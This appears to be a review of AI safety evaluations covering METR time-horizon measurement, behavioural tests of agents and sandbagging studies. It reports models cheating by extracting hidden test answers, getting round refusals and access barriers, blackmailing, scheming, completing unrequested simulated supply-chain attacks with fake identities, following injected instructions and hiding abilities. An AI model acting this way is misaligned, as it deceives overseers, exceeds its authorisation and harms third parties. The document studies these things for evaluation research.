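A developer with a danger level of 16 hours and a safety buffer for six months of progress might set its alarm threshold at 5.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, at an estimated 5.3 hours, would fall just below that threshold. But the estimate's confidence interval extends to 12 hours, so a developer that wanted 95% confidence that the model was below the threshold would have to treat it as above.

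Other models' horizons shifted more when METR changed the suite. GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes, and one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though the models had not changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new tasks and to chance. It had also switched testing software. When it ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the older one, but on the new tasks the software made very little difference. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new horizon measures something slightly different from the old one.

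Another weakness is that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, which matter most for the strongest models. It estimated the times for the other 26.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, the results still give a lower bound on its horizon but barely constrain how much longer it could be.

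This began to happen with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 12-hour estimate was twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee points out that the increase might have been a statistical artefact because the interval was so wide.

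In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR now warns that the suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but could not measure the difference. If a developer sets its danger level at 16 hours, the test can therefore show that a model has probably reached that level, but not how far a successor has exceeded it.

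The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would want several people for each task. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the work, because they might have to leave their jobs to do it. Also, if horizons double every four months, making a suite's longest tasks four times as long keeps the suite useful for only eight more months.

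### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

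METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When METR counted the runs with cheating as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours. When it discarded them, it lost the data for several of the longest tasks and got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

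Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the danger being tested. A faked result is a failure if the worry is that Sol might do AI research without supervision, because it doesn't advance the research. But finding and extracting hidden files is part of the ability to get out of a restricted environment, so counting it as failure would hide evidence of that danger. Even for research, the 11.3-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, is only a reasonable estimate of what Sol will do under that scaffold. A rule-out requires an upper bound on what Sol can do, and Sol might have been able to solve honestly the tasks on which it cheated. METR also notes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so better elicitation might change the figure.

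METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research work, did not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because METR had rejected all three horizons, it had to base this conclusion on other evidence and its staff's judgement. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's private reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's summary before publication, which is a reason for some caution about what it leaves out.

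According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that people would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR said a later model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Sandbagging, which lowers a model's score, is harder to spot than this kind of cheating, which raises it.

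### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

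Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can much more easily train models by trial and error on code and mathematics, where software can check each answer, than on choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

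These results matter for thresholds on AI research, because a model that writes excellent code but can't tell which experiment is worth running still needs a researcher to direct it. These tasks are also closer to the ability developers want to rule out. But they are less convenient than the older tasks, because people have to score the answers, which is slow, and a model's result depends on who scores it. The new long tasks also rely on estimates of how long a person would take. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but he thought a fuller understanding would take much more research.

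In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reanalyzed METR's results to account for uncertainty in the human task times. METR's original method treats each task's human time as exactly known, but METR often has only a few attempts to go on, leaves out the failed ones, and sometimes has no successful attempt at all. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats some people is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

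The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time changing by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might still affect this rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. AI also wrote nearly all the code for this reanalysis, so the exact percentages call for some caution until someone else reproduces them. The overall pattern makes sense, though, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate.

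### Criticisms of the time horizon

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that METR took over its tasks but call the time scale arbitrary. The time it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They argue that GPT-4 might succeed half the time on tasks that take people an average of 30 seconds if the tasks come from one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering problems, and 20 minutes if they come from another. METR's figure was four minutes. They also object to people drawing conclusions about all intellectual work from a graph about software.

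METR agrees with much of this criticism. It says that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. It also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which prevents one way of inflating task lengths. This is a fairly good answer to the critics if the purpose is to track progress. It does not help a developer set a threshold at 16 hours, because 16 hours on METR's software tasks might correspond to 2 hours or 100 hours in the field where the danger lies. The developer would have to determine how the two correspond for each danger separately.

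Nathan Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph* are about the tasks and the people. In METR's tasks, software scores the answer, nobody competes with the agent, a single mistake seldom ruins everything, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. METR itself listed these differences from real work and rated its tasks for how messy they were. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. The 30% is out of date, because the models date from March 2025 or earlier. METR accepts the general point, and reports that agents' performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of software checking it.

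This criticism matters less for safety thresholds when developers use low scores to rule out danger. If the test tasks are easier than real tasks, a high score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but a low score is better evidence that it is safe. The same applies to another of Witkin's points, that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection have public solutions. Models may have seen these solutions in training, and memorised answers inflate scores. A bigger risk for a developer trying to rule out danger is errors that make a model look weaker than it is, caused for example by a poor scaffold or a small computing budget.

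Witkin also objects to METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans. For its first suite, METR used 286 successful human attempts on 97 of the tasks, or about three per task, from people it had recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, but it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly and successfully, including one for beating everyone else's time on a task. Slow workers would make horizons too long, whereas leaving out failed attempts makes them too short, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel exactly. Three attempts per task are too few to estimate how long software engineers in general would take. They may be enough to show which tasks are harder and by roughly how much, which is mostly what METR needs, but setting a precise threshold requires more.

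Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with figures from inside the companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates, which are extrapolated from a general index of ability rather than measured by METR, would be 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also notes that specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR times, who are less familiar with the tasks. A tenfold difference could explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of three or four, some of which may come from work that passes tests but is unusable.

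These criticisms weaken the absolute horizons more than the growth rate. METR has relied on the growth rate in its own risk assessments. Its main aim in reviewing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, was to bound the risk from the next six months of development by extending past trends. Its previous review had found it very unlikely that incremental development beyond GPT-5 would produce models capable of automating AI research or replicating themselves, unless the trend broke dramatically. This kind of argument can still hold if the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of two, as long as the danger is several doublings away.

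That distance has since shrunk. In the spring of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' unpublished information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR thought they plausibly had the motive as well, which no measurement of task length could have revealed.

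## Tests of whether agents seek power or exceed their instructions

In a behavioural test, the agent needs some reason to misbehave and an acceptable alternative. Suppose it has to finish a report by noon, and using a colleague's password would save it an hour. If it uses the password in 30 of 100 runs, that 30% rate applies only to that situation. A later deadline or one sentence about passwords in the instructions might reduce it to 3%. Capability tests depend on their set-up too, but there the testers want the model's best performance, so they can adjust the set-up to improve it. It's much less clear which set-up is right for measuring an agent's inclination to misbehave.

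### From questionnaires to simulated workplaces

Early tests asked models what they would want or do. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write large numbers of questions, such as whether the model would want more resources or object to a shutdown. In some cases, larger models and models with more training on human ratings gave more answers in favour of gaining resources and preserving their goals. Such answers are easy to collect, but a model trained on a lot of science fiction may write that it fears shutdown and never do anything to prevent one.

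Pan and colleagues (2023) tested agents on their choices in text adventure games rather than their answers to questions. Their MACHIAVELLI benchmark labels when an agent deceives, harms others or gains power, which lets researchers count instances of power-seeking. Agents trained to score points tended to behave worse, though the researchers could steer them towards better conduct. But gaining power is often the goal of these games, so an agent that does so is little evidence of how it would behave with access to a company's servers.

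In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave each agent tools and a goal, and left documents among its files indicating that its developers wanted something else or planned to replace it. Several models secretly acted against the developers, for instance by interfering with oversight or deliberately doing badly on a test, and some denied it when questioned. Many of the prompts strongly urged the agent to put its goal first, but some models still schemed without that urging, though less often.

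Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In some runs the company planned to replace the model, in others the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and in others both were true. The emails also contained information that the model could use against the executive responsible. Models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in at least some runs, and for some models either the planned replacement or the goal conflict was enough motive by itself.

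The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious exercise. It doesn't prove that the belief caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not assign the belief, and whatever led the model to its conclusion in a given run may also have influenced what it did next.

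OpenAI and Apollo then tried to train the behaviour away by teaching two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting (Schoen et al., 2025). Covert actions became much rarer across a wide range of tests but did not disappear. The trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested. Because this awareness itself reduces covert action, some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

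### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Developers now run suites of such tests before a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already found Sol more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks. OpenAI ran most of the tests in the comparison without the safeguards that normally surround the model, to see what the model itself would do.

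Two of the tests begin just after the agent has met an obstacle. In one, a second model has refused a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did. In the other test, the obstacle is a workplace restriction, such as a message denying access to a file. Sol looked for another way to achieve the same thing in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI counts this as a failure because it goes against the spirit of the restriction, though the stakes in these cases were mostly low and an employee who asked a colleague for a copy of the file might be doing the right thing.

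OpenAI built another test after the July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It also warns that results from two planted targets in unusually hard exercises are limited evidence about other situations.

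In another test, which involved other agents, the tested agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, and had access to a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read the board and sometimes used it, but never followed the instructions.

The office tests most closely resemble ordinary work. Agents handled email, sales software and web pages. The instructions were ambiguous and some files were confusingly similar, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tasks, compared with 3.4% for Astra. When OpenAI added its standard instructions on when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. That drop of more than half for Sol suggests that many of its failures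 happened because it misunderstood what the user had authorised, since an agent determined to gain access would have less reason to change its behaviour.

Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. With samples of this size, chance can't explain the difference between the models. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because testing time was short and Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

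### AISI's simulated attack

AISI got a much less favourable result. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The scenario was based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real system.

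In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means getting malicious code into software other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 went through fewer tests. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the exercise. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

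UK AISI also varied the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 in 500 (0.4%) when they excluded the internet more explicitly. The system card was published more than three weeks before UK AISI's own account of 28 September, so the difference between 12% and 29.2% may come from later changes to the test. It may also come from a different way of counting.

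This makes it unlikely that Astra was determined to attack regardless of its instructions. Astra was the most dangerous of the three models in this simulation, even though it took the most care over permission. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go out of bounds, it considered the scope of its task every time. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply that told it to use its best judgement, including in some cases where it had recognised the reply as automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

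The following rates are the share of runs or tasks in which each model misbehaved. Sol does worse in every test but the last.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tries to get round a reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a workplace barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted target outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
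| Causes an unintended outcome in office work, with standard instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsifies data in a research project | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

In both the planted-target test and the supply-chain test, an agent stuck on a hard hacking problem can attack something that isn't part of the problem. A developer would conclude from the first test alone that Astra had stopped doing this, and from the second alone that it had got worse. One possible explanation is that training against cheating taught Astra to leave the exercise's own infrastructure alone, but not strangers' software on the internet. If so, good results on one kind of boundary are weak evidence that an agent will respect another.

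AISI has also tested whether agents sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the safety research. When they refused, the researchers couldn't observe what they would have done if they had accepted. Astra also committed no sabotage on AISI's version of this test, and its result is more informative because it very rarely refused.

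### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Many people object that scenarios like these produce the behaviour they are supposed to detect. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) makes this case by comparing research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted to find language, relied on striking anecdotes, and read a great deal into ambiguous gestures. The paper argues that work on AI has similar habits, with too few control conditions, too little theory about what scheming is, and too much talk of what models want. If a prompt tells a model to pursue its goal above everything else, and the scenario leaves a way to do so by cheating, the test may only measure how well the model follows a hint.

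OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both stressed that artificial stress tests don't necessarily reflect real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic added that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in tasks with external tools.

The usual reply is that such tests are meant to show what can happen, not how often it does. Engineers who crash a car into a wall at high speed aren't estimating how often people drive into walls. If a model blackmails somebody in a contrived situation, its training did not rule out blackmail. This reply is reasonable, but the hint can still affect what the test shows to be possible. If a model cheats after being urged to win at any cost, the test shows that it can be talked into cheating, which a developer would guard against differently from unprompted cheating.

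Control conditions help to tell these apart, and the 2026 tests include more of them. For example, Apollo ran its tests with and without an explanation of the harm, and AISI used two versions of the scope. AISI's scenario is also arguably more realistic than an invented company full of incriminating emails, because it imitates things that models had already done. One objection is that an automated reply saying "use your best judgement" could pass for approval, and a person in a hurry might read it that way.

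A more serious difficulty is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI didn't know how far this influenced the attacks, but it noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. An agent that behaves badly only when it believes its environment is simulated could therefore still cause real harm if it is mistaken.

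Even a perfectly realistic test wouldn't show how often agents misbehave in use, because it doesn't measure how often the tested situation arises. Suppose that users start a million sessions a day, and that one in 10,000 gives the agent a hard security problem with an open internet connection and unclear limits. At AISI's 12% rate, that would mean 12 attacks a day. With clear limits and a rate of 0.4%, it would mean about three a week. If the situation arises in one session in ten million, the 12% rate would mean one attack about every 80 days. Estimating how often the situation arises requires records of what users ask for.

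### Safe or merely incapable

An agent can also pass a behavioural test because it isn't capable enough to carry out the unsafe action. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that operate a phone. In one example, a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page that requires a paid subscription. It can stop and ask the user, which is safe, or subscribe, which is unsafe. If it taps somewhere irrelevant instead, it avoids the purchase but hasn't shown any judgement.

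The researchers collected 700 such moments from real phone interactions in more than 130 apps and asked eight models for the next action. They sorted each answer into safe, unsafe or neither, and based their main results on the 684 cases that software could score. Four of the models show why the third category matters:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe, when it did either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
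| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM 9B took unsafe actions in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its rate was low largely because it often failed to engage with the decision. It did nothing relevant in 71.5% of cases and chose wrongly in a third of the rest. If an update enabled it to engage every time and its judgement stayed the same, a developer who had approved it for its low rate would see that rate rise to about 33%.

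The third category does seem to measure ability. Models that were worse at ordinary phone tasks fell into it more often, and so did models that had to work without seeing the screen. But ability doesn't determine safety. MobileAgent 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at ordinary tasks, at 52.8% and 53.0%, yet MobileAgent took the unsafe action more than four times as often. The method tests only a single action, so it misses agents that go wrong gradually over a long task.

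*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by pairing each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless one that needs the same skills. For example, the risky task might involve installing a software package that secretly sends passwords to a stranger, while the harmless one involves installing a clean package. An agent gets a safety score for the risky task only if it completes the harmless one. The researchers also check the stranger's server for the passwords, since the agent's own record may show only a successful installation.

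Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, caused harm in 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted. It completed 92.0% of the twins, so inability doesn't explain the harm. Across the models, recognising a risk did not reliably stop an agent from going ahead. However, the 20.9% is a poor guide to ordinary coding, because every risky task contains a trap and the researchers tuned the traps to catch a small model. Falling for a trap is also different from seeking power.

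OpenAI has judged Astra able to break into many well-protected systems, so lack of skill almost certainly doesn't explain why it left the planted target alone. AISI's 6.3% for Sol is harder to interpret, because it counts only completed attacks. Sol would get that figure if it tried as often as Astra and succeeded about a fifth as often. A difference in skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra also engaged more often in unsanctioned attack activities in general. But a developer comparing two models' inclinations should report attempts separately from successes and check that the weaker model could have succeeded.

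### Whether developers have a numerical threshold for behaviour

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a numerical threshold for behaviour, such as a rate of unauthorised actions above which it would hold a model back. But OpenAI did not let its staff use Astra widely as a coding agent until the model had passed a set of alignment tests, and it now says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September it shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, but she did not give a figure for the bar (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

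Anthropic grades the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in words, and with Claude Mythos 5.1 it raised the grade from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left the company less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and alignment tests. Each of these alone justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that hid its aims well enough to pass the alignment tests might have misled people about the earlier models too.

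In practice, developers mostly compare a model with its predecessor. The comparison is informative because both models face the same contrived scenarios, but it is a weak standard. Almost any model would look good next to one that attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. Developers also don't treat the comparison as binding. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although it exceeded users' intent more than GPT-5.5 did. It also released the two GPT-6.2 models, although OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, says that they more often left known obstacles out of their reports than GPT-6 Astra did, while performing much like it on most alignment tests. Thezvi thinks that even equal scores amount to a decline, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

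A numerical threshold would have to vary with how much harm the action could do and specify the wording of the scenario. A limit of zero on every test would have blocked Astra for its 19% on workplace barriers, most of which were trivial. With a limit of 1% on supply-chain attacks, Astra would fail by a wide margin on AISI's vaguer instructions, and a developer free to choose the wording would be tempted to use the clearer instructions.

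Even then, Astra might not pass. Two attacks in 500 runs is a rate of 0.4%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.3% if the runs are independent. To show that the rate was below 1%, AISI would have needed about 630 runs with no more than two attacks.

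## Experiments on whether tests find a model's full ability

Researchers can find out how much a test misses by giving the model a larger budget, better tools or some extra training, and measuring how far its score rises. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score in an ordinary test and what it could do with the best elicitation. Researchers can also hide a known ability in a model, then see whether colleagues can find it.

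### Larger budgets

Testers usually measure an agent's budget in *tokens*, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than usual on five tests (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). When a run grew too long for the model to take in, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could keep submitting new answers.

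| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

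The gains on the two software tests were small mostly because the usual token budgets for those tests are already generous. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success on them rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, extra tokens barely helped even from a very low starting point. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

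Cybersecurity tests, which matter more for safety thresholds, showed no sign of a general limit to improvement from more tokens. UK AISI ran ten models on 71 short hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens each, and all ten were still improving at the end. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI reports that no model finished this attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

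Yet AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons in cybersecurity. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over time. This is sensible for tracking progress, but a developer should not use the resulting horizon to conclude that a model is below a threshold, since the cap is a twelfth of the smallest budget that was enough for The Last Ones. A fixed cap also cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine whether a model crosses a high threshold.

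*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found a similar pattern outside cybersecurity when it compared four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving as the budget grew, although each tenfold increase eventually brought a smaller gain than the one before. A tester who stops at a million tokens can therefore expect someone with a larger budget to get better performance from the same model.

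McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks. If testers keep the same small budget from year to year, they may underestimate each new model by more than the last. Readers often can't check for this, because 42 of the 61 published sources the researchers examined gave no token limit.

### Repeated attempts

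A model that can submit several answers does better than one that has to stop after the first. In the AISI experiment, repeated submissions raised success by 6 to 17 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't.

These scores count a task as solved if any of the answers is correct. That suits hacking, where an attacker usually notices when an attack has worked, but not medical advice, since a patient can't tell which of five answers to believe.

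Testers also have to decide whether to use their budget on one long run or divide it among several shorter ones. Dividing it into ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. Testers who keep dividing the budget in the way that worked best for older models may therefore underestimate newer ones.

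### Scaffolds and faulty tests

A bigger budget doesn't help an agent that lacks a tool it needs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults that testers found by reading records of what agents did. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failures, and adding a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. A bug in METR's scoring led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on another test, a grader with overly strict margins led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

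The researchers also examined a test in which agents handle requests from airline customers. They looked at how often an agent succeeded on all five tries at a task. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this figure by nearly 50%. An agent has to avoid a fault five times to pass by this measure, so small faults lower this figure more than they would lower an average success rate.

A scaffold's effect depends partly on who built it. Companies increasingly train models to work with in-house tools, and Kirgis and colleagues report that this can make the models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. Outside testers who use one scaffold for every company's models can compare the models fairly, but may underestimate what all of them can do. Refusals also lower scores, because a model that declines a dangerous task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it.

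Repairing such faults usually costs much less than training a model, but somebody has to notice them first, and nobody can be sure that none remain. The largest scaffold effect in this literature is still the one Barnett and Thiergart describe for GPT-4 Turbo, and the people who ran the original test presumably didn't think their scaffold was bad.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

All these experiments assume that the model is trying to succeed. To study sandbagging, researchers need a model whose real ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced a way to make one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's real ability, then leave it out and test whether other methods recover that ability.

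*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Greenblatt's group found that fine-tuning on a few good answers often recovered a model's hidden abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) found that some hidden abilities could be recovered only by fine-tuning, so a tester who can't train the model may miss them completely. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that models could be prompted or fine-tuned to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, so good results on other tests don't rule out sandbagging.

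### The auditing game

In the most thorough trial of detection methods, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, FAR.AI (a safety research organisation) and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and gave some of the models harmless oddities, such as frequent double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

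The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging on nearly everything. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the answers of a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weak model.

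One of the honest models, Yew, was a small model padded to look large. The blue team gave a 95% probability that it was sandbagging, partly because it did worse than they expected for its apparent size. Testers who expect a new model to be strong could easily make the same mistake and see its weaknesses as deliberate.

Prompting also misled the team. It tried prompts that should not have helped an honest model, including Bible verses, because it expected a jump in the score to expose a sandbagger. But seemingly random prompts often improved the honest models just as much. Probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, pointed to Cedar. But they also responded to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

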